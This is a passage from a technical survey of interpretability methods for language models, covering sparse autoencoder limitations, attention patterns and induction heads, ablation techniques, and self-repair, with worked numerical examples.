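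A latent for errors in computer code passed a more varied set of tests. It was active on a misspelt variable name in several programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising it on correct code made Claude invent an error message. Forcing it to a large negative value on faulty code made Claude predict the output the code would have produced without the fault. These results would not follow from a label such as "spelling mistakes".

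### Reconstruction error

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which may leave up to 35% outside the latents. To test whether the missing part matters, researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If the model's average loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with reconstructions and 8.0 with the activations set to zero, the reconstructions raise the loss only 4% as much as zeroing does. That percentage is low because zeroing raises the loss so much, but a rise of 0.2 still means that the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average.

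SAEs with the same squared error can harm a model's predictions to different degrees. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs did less harm than other types with the same squared error and sparsity, though the researchers were less confident in these runs than in their GPT-2 runs.

Even a large SAE can lack latents for concepts the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the less likely it was to have a latent. They estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working latents. If the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, finding concepts ten times as rare takes about 100 times as many operations. Templeton and colleagues expected finding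 every feature in every layer to take much more computation than training Claude itself, which they considered untenable.

Defenders of SAEs reply that a concept without its own latent may still be present as a combination of latents. For instance, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Defenders also point out that researchers can keep the unreconstructed part when they intervene, as in the bridge experiment, so that the SAE's errors don't affect the model's behaviour. Keeping that part doesn't explain what it contains, however.

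### Dead latents

Some latents stop responding to anything during training. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive across 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. Some of the latents counted as dead may represent rare concepts. A latent for a concept that appears at random once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of staying inactive for 10 million tokens.

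Dead latents waste computation, but there are effective remedies. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues added a loss term that gives dead latents a training signal, and found that almost none remained at the end of training. The 65% figure therefore reflects one training procedure more than a limit of the method.

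### Splitting and absorption

The latents also depend on how many the researcher chooses to have. The smallest Claude SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. This is called feature splitting, and it can be helpful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But the number of latents for a concept is therefore little evidence of how the model itself divides up that concept.

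Absorption is more harmful. Chanin and colleagues described how a general latent can fail to activate on some of the inputs it appears to cover because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words that start with S may activate on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent.

The penalty on active latents encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct it with a total activation of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the directions reconstructs it equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Since "short" always starts with S, combining the two never causes an error, and the SAE lowers its loss by leaving the general latent inactive. TopK creates a similar incentive, because using one latent instead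 of two lets another latent be active. In the running prompt, a latent for repeated names might stay inactive at the second "John" because a latent for repeated Johns has absorbed its direction.

A researcher who read only the examples that most strongly activate the general latent would miss its gaps. To find them, the researcher can train a probe for the same concept and look for inputs where the probe responds, the latent does not, and another active latent points in the probe's direction. Training the probe requires the labels that SAEs were meant to avoid. Defenders can reply that a latent with gaps still reveals a concept the researcher might not have thought to look for. Barez and colleagues suggest that probes and other supervised methods may be more reliable for concepts that are already known.

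### Different seeds, different latents

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered the model's true features, the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP block, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

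Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other and makes the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have one of about 0.04 in size.)

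SAEs trained on the Pythia model with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the overlap was 30%. The unshared fraction fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. Even with nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The most similar latent in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable latents that training with another seed would have produced, so the absence of a latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

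Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement rose with longer training and fell as the number of latents increased. TopK SAEs, which avoid shrinkage, agreed less than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2, but they used L1 SAEs with fewer latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether more training data makes latents reproducible.

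Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features that the model uses. This is a reasonable defence of using SAEs to find a direction and then test it by intervention, but it doesn't support the more ambitious hope of listing everything a model represents to check that nothing dangerous is there.

The seed can also affect comparisons between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope began with the same seed. Another group's success in matching latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depends partly on that shared seed. Checking a result on GPT-2 small against nine seeds would take about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations for the SAEs, although all nine could share one run of the model.

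### Latents from random networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well a language model can describe its latents and then use those descriptions to recognise where the latents are active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) tested whether high scores show that an SAE has found something learned by the model it was trained on. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language.

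Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each of 100 latents sampled from each SAE. It then received excerpts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in larger ones. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

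A random network can produce such latents because it still turns each token into a consistent vector, and later layers preserve much of that information. In one random version of the largest model, a latent's strongest examples all contained the word "tasks". Such a latent is easy to describe, but it reflects the input text rather than anything the network learned. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. The scores fell almost to chance, which confirmed that consistent vectors matter.

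Trained networks did have different latents, even though the average score hid the difference. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents covered many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions. In random models, the latents did not become more complex with depth.

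Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have found learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Language may be a harder case for these scores because single words already produce sparse, easily described features.

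They recommend comparing every SAE with one trained on a random version of the same model. For GPT-2 small, this would take another $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ operations, doubling the training compute. The entropy measure adds almost no computation, because it uses strongly activating examples that the researcher has already collected to describe the latents.

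## Attention patterns

Only attention heads move information between token positions. Each head computes a table of weights, its attention pattern, that determines how much it takes from each position. Reading these weights requires no labels or extra training. Probes and sparse autoencoders can find information at a position, but they do not show which earlier position it came from.

### Reading one head

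Row $i$ of the table holds the weights $A_{ij}$ that position $i$ gives to each position $j$. They are the softmax of the scaled query-key scores, so each row sums to 1. For the running prompt, the table is 15 by 15, and only 120 of its 225 entries can be above zero because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Suppose at the final "to", a head's scaled scores are 4 for "Mary", 3 for the start token and 0 for each of the other 13 tokens. The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which give weights of 62% for "Mary", 23% for the start token and about 1% for each of the rest. Researchers would say the head attends mainly to "Mary".

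This head may copy Mary's name into the answer, but a head that lowers the logit of every name it attends to could have exactly the same pattern. The pattern may also differ on other text. For example, earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the highest weight in only 42% of cases.

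To make such checks easier, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating attention heads. The tool is modelled on the displays researchers already use for neurons and features.

### Memory

The model computes every pattern during an ordinary forward pass, so the main extra cost is memory. All 144 patterns on the running prompt contain 32,400 numbers. At 1,000 tokens they contain

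$$144 \times 1{,}000^2 = 144 \text{ million numbers,}$$

or 576 megabytes at four bytes each. Doubling the length quadruples the total. A model with as many heads and a 100,000-token prompt would need almost 6 terabytes.

Fast attention code avoids storing the full attention patterns by computing the weights in small blocks and discarding each block after use. A researcher who wants the patterns must therefore switch to slower code or recompute them from the queries and keys, which contain only 18 million numbers at 1,000 tokens. The last position's row from every head is often enough to study one prediction, and saving these rows takes 144,000 numbers.

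### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, separated a head's choice of position from its effect on the output. Leaving out the scaling, the score and the head's output are

$$s_{ij} = h_i^{\top}W_{QK}h_j, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}h_j$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$ combines the query and key weights and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ combines the value and output weights. The first matrix determines where the head looks. The second determines what an attended token adds to the residual stream. If two positions attend equally to "Mary", the head copies the same vector from "Mary" to both.

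In a model with one attention layer and no MLP blocks, these matrices translate directly into effects on tokens. Each head raises or lowers the probability of three-token patterns: an earlier token, the current token and the next token. The query-key weights relate only the earlier and current tokens, and the value-output weights relate only the earlier and next tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that this split can cause predictable mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither set of weights links "in" to "mind".

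Reading the matrices in full is impractical because, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's table of effects on next tokens has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore used eigenvalues to test whether a head copies. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads. The test describes average behaviour, so a head that passes it can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

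For a GPT-2 small head, the full table would fill about 10 gigabytes, but the eigenvalues come from a 64-by-64 matrix. Building that matrix takes about 10 billion operations, roughly as many as three forward passes on the running prompt. This calculation covers only the direct route from a token's embedding through the head to the output. Heads in GPT-2 small also read the output of MLP blocks and earlier heads, and later blocks can transform the heads' own output.

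### Induction heads

With two attention layers, one head can use information that another has already moved. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models used this mainly to continue repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- **Prefix matching.** The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
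- **Copying.** The head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Random tokens matter because ordinary text would let a head pass by attending to words that are grammatically likely to come next.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the mechanism with a text containing "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr D". The tokens of "Dursley" are "D", "urs" and "ley". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "urs" attends to "D" and records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "D". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "D" matches keys that carry this record, so the head attends to "urs" and raises its logit.

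A single attention layer can't do this, because the key at "urs" would not contain information about the token before it. The induction head's pattern shows where the prediction came from, but not that it depended on the previous-token head. The previous-token head's pattern is even less informative on its own, because it doesn't show that another head will use the result. In the running prompt, an induction head at the second "John" would attend to "went", the word after the first "John", even though the word after the second "John" is "gave".

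### How much induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the tendency of models to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured in-context learning as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed constant. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

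Something else that formed at the same time could explain this pattern, so the researchers changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \alpha k_j + (1-\alpha)k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, during training. This removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it earlier. Making induction easier is therefore enough to bring the improvement forward, but large models could still add other mechanisms later in training.

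Removing heads from trained models gave stronger evidence. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared when the induction heads were removed. In small models with MLP blocks, the researchers considered the evidence only suggestive that induction heads were the main cause of in-context learning. They did not run the test on their full-size models. The test used 10,000 examples for each head at each training checkpoint, and the computation required grows faster than model size, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 21 times as much. On GPT-2 small, with 512 tokens per example, testing every head at one checkpoint would take about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, close to the $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ needed to train one sparse autoencoder.

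The measure also has a flaw. Removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning, probably because it made ordinary predictions worse and left copying more room to improve them.

Later work extends the causal evidence to somewhat larger models, though on an artificial task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic token sequences when the researchers removed all the induction heads. The performance of a 3-billion-parameter model also dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

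In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how a simplified transformer trains and found that the time until an induction head forms grows roughly with the square of the context length.

Some induction heads do more than literal copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that attends to the corresponding next word in another language during translation. Another was tested on lines such as "April fish" and "January bird", each labelled with a number for its type, and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These examples make a wider role for induction heads plausible, but the researchers chose them for their interesting behaviour.

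### Is attention an explanation?

Long before this work on circuits, researchers used attention weights to explain a model's output, assuming that the words with the most weight mattered most. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged this practice using text models, mostly pre-transformer, with a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain an output, very different weights should produce a different output.

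For each input, "Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) randomly shuffled the attention weights, and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. On many inputs, very different weights gave almost the same prediction. This can happen when several positions carry similar information. Suppose two words in a film review would contribute scores of 2.0 and 1.9 towards a positive verdict. Weights of 90% and 10% give a total score of 1.99, or an 88.0% probability of a positive verdict. Reversing the weights gives 1.91, or 87.1%.

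In another 2019 test, Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weights to zero until the prediction changed. They often had to remove so many that they considered attention unsuitable for identifying the words responsible for the prediction, according to *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019).

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. A real model cannot choose a new distribution freely for each input, because the same parameters have to produce the weights for every input. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second model, $a$, to match the predictions $\hat{y}$ of the original model, $b$, while making its attention $\alpha$ as different as possible:

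$$L = \sum_{\text{inputs}} \left[d(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda D(\alpha_a, \alpha_b)\right]$$

Here $d$ and $D$ measure the differences in prediction and attention, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance.

This test is harder for the critics to pass, and its results depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method produced different attention on text classification but not on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. But failing to find an alternative is weak evidence that none exists. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that making the second model copy the first one's mistakes pushes it towards the same patterns in the data, and therefore similar attention.

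Jain and Wallace showed that changing a model's attention weights on a given input can have little effect on its output, so those weights are not the only possible account of that output. A second model that makes the same predictions across a dataset with different attention shows that the predictions don't require the first model's attention patterns, but the first model may still depend on them. The dispute is therefore partly about whether an explanation has to be unique. For a mechanistic claim about one model, it is more useful to change a particular head's pattern in that model and measure the effect.

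Elhage and colleagues argue that attention patterns in models without MLP blocks are straightforward to interpret when heads act separately, but that a simple reading can be wrong when one head's output changes another's queries, keys or values.

### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights over tokens must sum to 1, even when the prompt contains nothing relevant to the head. In that case, many heads place most of their weight on one token, often the first, which is called an attention sink. Elhage and colleagues found that the value vectors at these tokens are small, so the head adds little to the residual stream. The induction heads they studied attended to the start token when the current token had not occurred before.

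To correct for this, Elhage and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at that position. Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to the start token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 8% to "Mary", whose value vector has length 5. The products are 0.09 and 0.40, so the head moves over four times as much from "Mary". The correction takes almost no computation, but it measures only the size of what the head moves, and a large vector may have little effect on the answer.

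Haklay and colleagues instead ignored the start token and rescaled the remaining weights. In this example, the share on "Mary" becomes 80%. But rescaling can make an almost idle head look active. A head with 99% of its weight on the start token and 0.8% on "Mary" would also show 80% for "Mary".

A sink can matter even though it carries little information. If a researcher prevented the first head from attending to the start token, the softmax would raise Mary's weight from 8% to 80%, and the head would add ten times as much of Mary's value vector to the residual stream. Masking the start token would therefore make it look like an important source of information, when its role is to limit how much the head adds to the stream.

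### Explaining why a head attends

Anthropic researchers have tried to explain the patterns themselves in terms of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Since a head's score is a product of the streams at two positions, they could expand it into a sum over pairs of latents:

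$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} z_m^{(i)} z_n^{(j)}\, d_m^{\top}W_{QK}d_n + \text{bias and error terms}$$

If a latent has strength 2 at the query position, another has strength 3 at the key position, and the product of their directions through $W_{QK}$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. If scores aren't scaled before the softmax, this multiplies the key position's attention weight relative to the other positions by about 20.

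Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". The heads that carried the name seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. An earlier step moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", mainly through an interaction between latents for first names and latents for titles that precede names. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" latents from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to change roughly 3 to 10% of heads to get this effect, perhaps because other heads compensated. Freezing the other heads' patterns cut the number of changes needed by more than half.

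The attention pattern can also contain the information that determines an answer. Haiku output "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The latents on "banana" did not clearly explain the difference, but one group of heads attended to that token and carried information from it when the colour matched, and another group did so when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

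The method still explains attention scores better than attention patterns. Positions compete for attention, so a full account must also explain why the head did not attend to other positions, and finding these inhibitory effects takes manual inspection. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, latents for "correct answer" helped explain why the model attended to 1945. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model had computed those latents, because the autoencoders' reconstruction errors hid some of the inputs.

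Once GPT-2 small has an autoencoder for every layer, the expansion takes little computation. With 50 active latents per position, expanding every score on the running prompt would take about 27 billion operations, or seven forward passes. But it would produce 43 million pairs, so the researcher must first decide which heads and positions to examine. Kamath and colleagues did this by calculating how much each head contributed to the connection between two features.

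Even a single head may be the wrong unit for this analysis. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe multitoken transcoders, which learn features that pass through weighted combinations of heads.

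## Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation, which replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, can test whether the model's answer depends on a head, which an attention pattern alone cannot show. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $m$ is the measure of success on prompt $x$, such as the logit difference. The component's normal output is $z_1$ and its replacement is $z_2$. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 2, the effect is 1. The same test works for a neuron, a head or a whole block, but its result depends on the choice of $z_2$.

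### Three replacement values

Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random. (Researchers also use mean ablation on everything outside a proposed circuit, and resampling to test a complete hypothesis about one.)

Suppose a component outputs 10 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half. A later layer has learned to subtract 11, so it normally works with −1 or +1. Zero ablation leaves it with −11, far outside its usual range. Mean ablation leaves it with 0, which shifts the component's output by only 1 but removes the distinction between the two kinds of input. Resampling leaves it with −1 or +1 at random, which is the wrong value half the time.

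*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A large effect under zero ablation may therefore come entirely from losing the average. Such an effect still matters to someone who wants to delete the head from the model, but it doesn't show that the head carries information about the prompt.

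Even zero ablation is easy to get wrong. GPT-2's attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into 768 numbers and multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes the heads together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that setting 64 of the 768 numbers to zero after this multiplication removes part of every head's output instead of removing one head. To remove one head, the code has to zero that head's 64 numbers before the multiplication.

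### What the dataset removes

In mean ablation, the dataset used to compute the mean determines which information is removed. Suppose a researcher ablates a head that detects the repeated name at the second "John" in the running prompt. Replacing the head's output with its average over general web text removes almost everything specific to the prompt, including that the sentence is about people giving things.

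Averaging over prompts such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" keeps the sentence's form but removes the names' identities. It also keeps the information that the giver's name is repeated, because that is true of every prompt in the dataset, so the head would look unimportant. If the dataset instead contains prompts with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", the average also removes the information about repetition, and the logit difference should fall.

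Corresponding words also need to be at the same position in every prompt, so that an average at the giver's name doesn't include activations from "store". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) computes a separate average at each token position for this reason.

### Averages the model never produces

The component in the example never outputs its mean, 11. This matters when later layers don't respond in proportion to the component's output, which is often the case. Suppose a later part of the network computes $(a - 11)^2$ from the output $a$, which gives 1 on every normal input. Mean ablation changes the result to 0, so the component appears to matter to this calculation. Resampling always gives 1, which correctly shows that the calculation does not depend on which of the two values the component outputs.

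Resampling avoids the problem because every replacement is a value the component has produced. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes it as probably the most principled choice. The combination of activations can still be unnatural, because one head now carries information about Anna while the others carry information about Mary.

Resampling is also noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially between replacements. If the effects of single replacements have a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, the average of 15 has a standard error of about 0.15.

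### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that all three replacements mix two kinds of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component supplied. "Spoofing" is the insertion of misleading information, as when a resampled head makes later layers treat the prompt as if it were about Anna. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that does the least harm:

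$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L\left(M(x, a),\, M(x)\right)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(x, a)$ is its prediction when the component outputs $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. There is no formula for $a^{*}$, so the researcher starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

No other prompt-independent replacement can give a lower expected loss. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from the fixed values it might take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra loss under the other methods to spoofing.

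On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation for the median attention head or MLP block was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. A more targeted test replaces each component's output with its value on the same sentence with other names. Optimal ablation's ranking of components had a correlation of 0.91 with this test's ranking, compared with 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

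Optimal ablation can also understate a component's importance, because the trained constant can contain information about the dataset even though it contains none about the individual prompt. If "Mary" were the right answer to 80% of the prompts, the constant could raise the logit of "Mary" and hide the effect of removing a head that normally identifies the name. Balancing the answers across the dataset reduces this risk.

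### Cost

Testing every head takes 144 passes per prompt. Mean ablation also needs one run over a dataset to compute the averages for all heads. Storing these averages takes about half a megabyte, with 64 numbers per head at each of 15 positions. Resampling with 15 replacements multiplies the number of passes by 15. Optimal ablation needs a separate training run for each head.

The table gives the operations needed to test all 144 heads on 100 prompts of 15 tokens. It assumes 1,000 prompts for the means and 16,000 training examples per head for optimal ablation. The last column uses Li and Janson's figures for the median component.

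| Method | Operations | Loss relative to optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ | 9.0 |
| Mean | $5.7 \times 10^{13}$ | 3.0 |
| Resampling, 15 replacements | $8.0 \times 10^{14}$ | 5.6 |
| Optimal | $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ | 1.0 |

Mean ablation is the best trade-off on these figures, since it takes only 7% more computation than zero ablation. Optimal ablation takes about as much computation as fitting the J-lens.

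### How much the choice matters

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, and that researchers often do not state these choices explicitly. Several recent studies have repeated their experiments with a different replacement to check whether their conclusions hold.

Zero and mean ablation mostly give similar results for heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani removed sets of these components from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of neurons. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 41% with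 zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation.

The choice of ablation method affects the size of an effect more than whether it appears. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons associated with different domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In one domain, accuracy fell by 8.5 points under zero ablation and 6.2 under mean ablation. In another, it fell by 6.2 points under zero ablation and 8.0 under mean ablation. The study's main conclusion held under both methods, but neither consistently reduced accuracy more.

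GPT-2 is an exception to the agreement between zero and mean ablation. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablated the 1% of residual-stream units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The effects of the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models but at only 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, where average activations are often far from zero. Results from GPT-2 small are therefore worth checking with both methods.

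The choice of replacement value also affected the comparison with random units. Across the models Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested, zero ablation reduced accuracy by 7.6% for the chosen units and 1.7% for random ones. Mean ablation reduced it by 7.9% and 5.8%, which is much weaker evidence that the chosen units matter more than random ones. *Thinking Sparks!* likewise found that its mean-ablation variants often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

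Zero ablation also causes problems for methods that estimate effects from gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that did well when replacements came from another input did much worse under zero ablation. This is probably because a gradient describes small changes, and zero can be far from a component's normal output.

Whether ablation uses zero, mean or resampled values, a large effect needs a random control, as in amnesic probing. In the Llama experiment, removing the five chosen heads reduced GSM8K performance by about 40%, while removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%. Comparing effects across tasks is a stricter control. Li and Subramani found that removing the heads and MLP blocks identified for one task often harmed an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own components.

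### Self-repair

Small effects are harder to interpret, because later components can compensate for the one removed. McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation, called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", whose answer is "baseball".

"The Hydra Effect" ablated one attention layer at a time and measured every other layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer. After some ablations, a later attention layer contributed much more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the ablated layer's normal contribution explained 92% of the variance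 in compensation.

Dropout can't fully explain these backups, because DeepMind trained this model without it. An earlier proposal was that dropout causes them, since it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text, using resampling. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

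$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 after ablation, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablation raised the correct logit.

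Part of this repair is a side effect of layer normalisation. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream and lowers the factor to $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 12, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.24 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5. At a ratio of 1.05, it would rise slightly. A logit difference is less sensitive to this, because enlarging a difference of 3 by 2% adds only 0.06.

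Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resampling ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, they attribute roughly 30% of self-repair to normalisation, but treat the figure as a rough guide. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

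Another part of the repair comes from neurons and heads that normally counteract earlier components. If one component adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later one to subtract 0.7, ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

On the running task, three heads in GPT-2 small do most of the copying of the right name to the output, and two later heads partly suppress this copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate the three copying heads, the two suppressing heads account for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads also respond to the ablation, but through a different mechanism.

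### Interpreting a small effect

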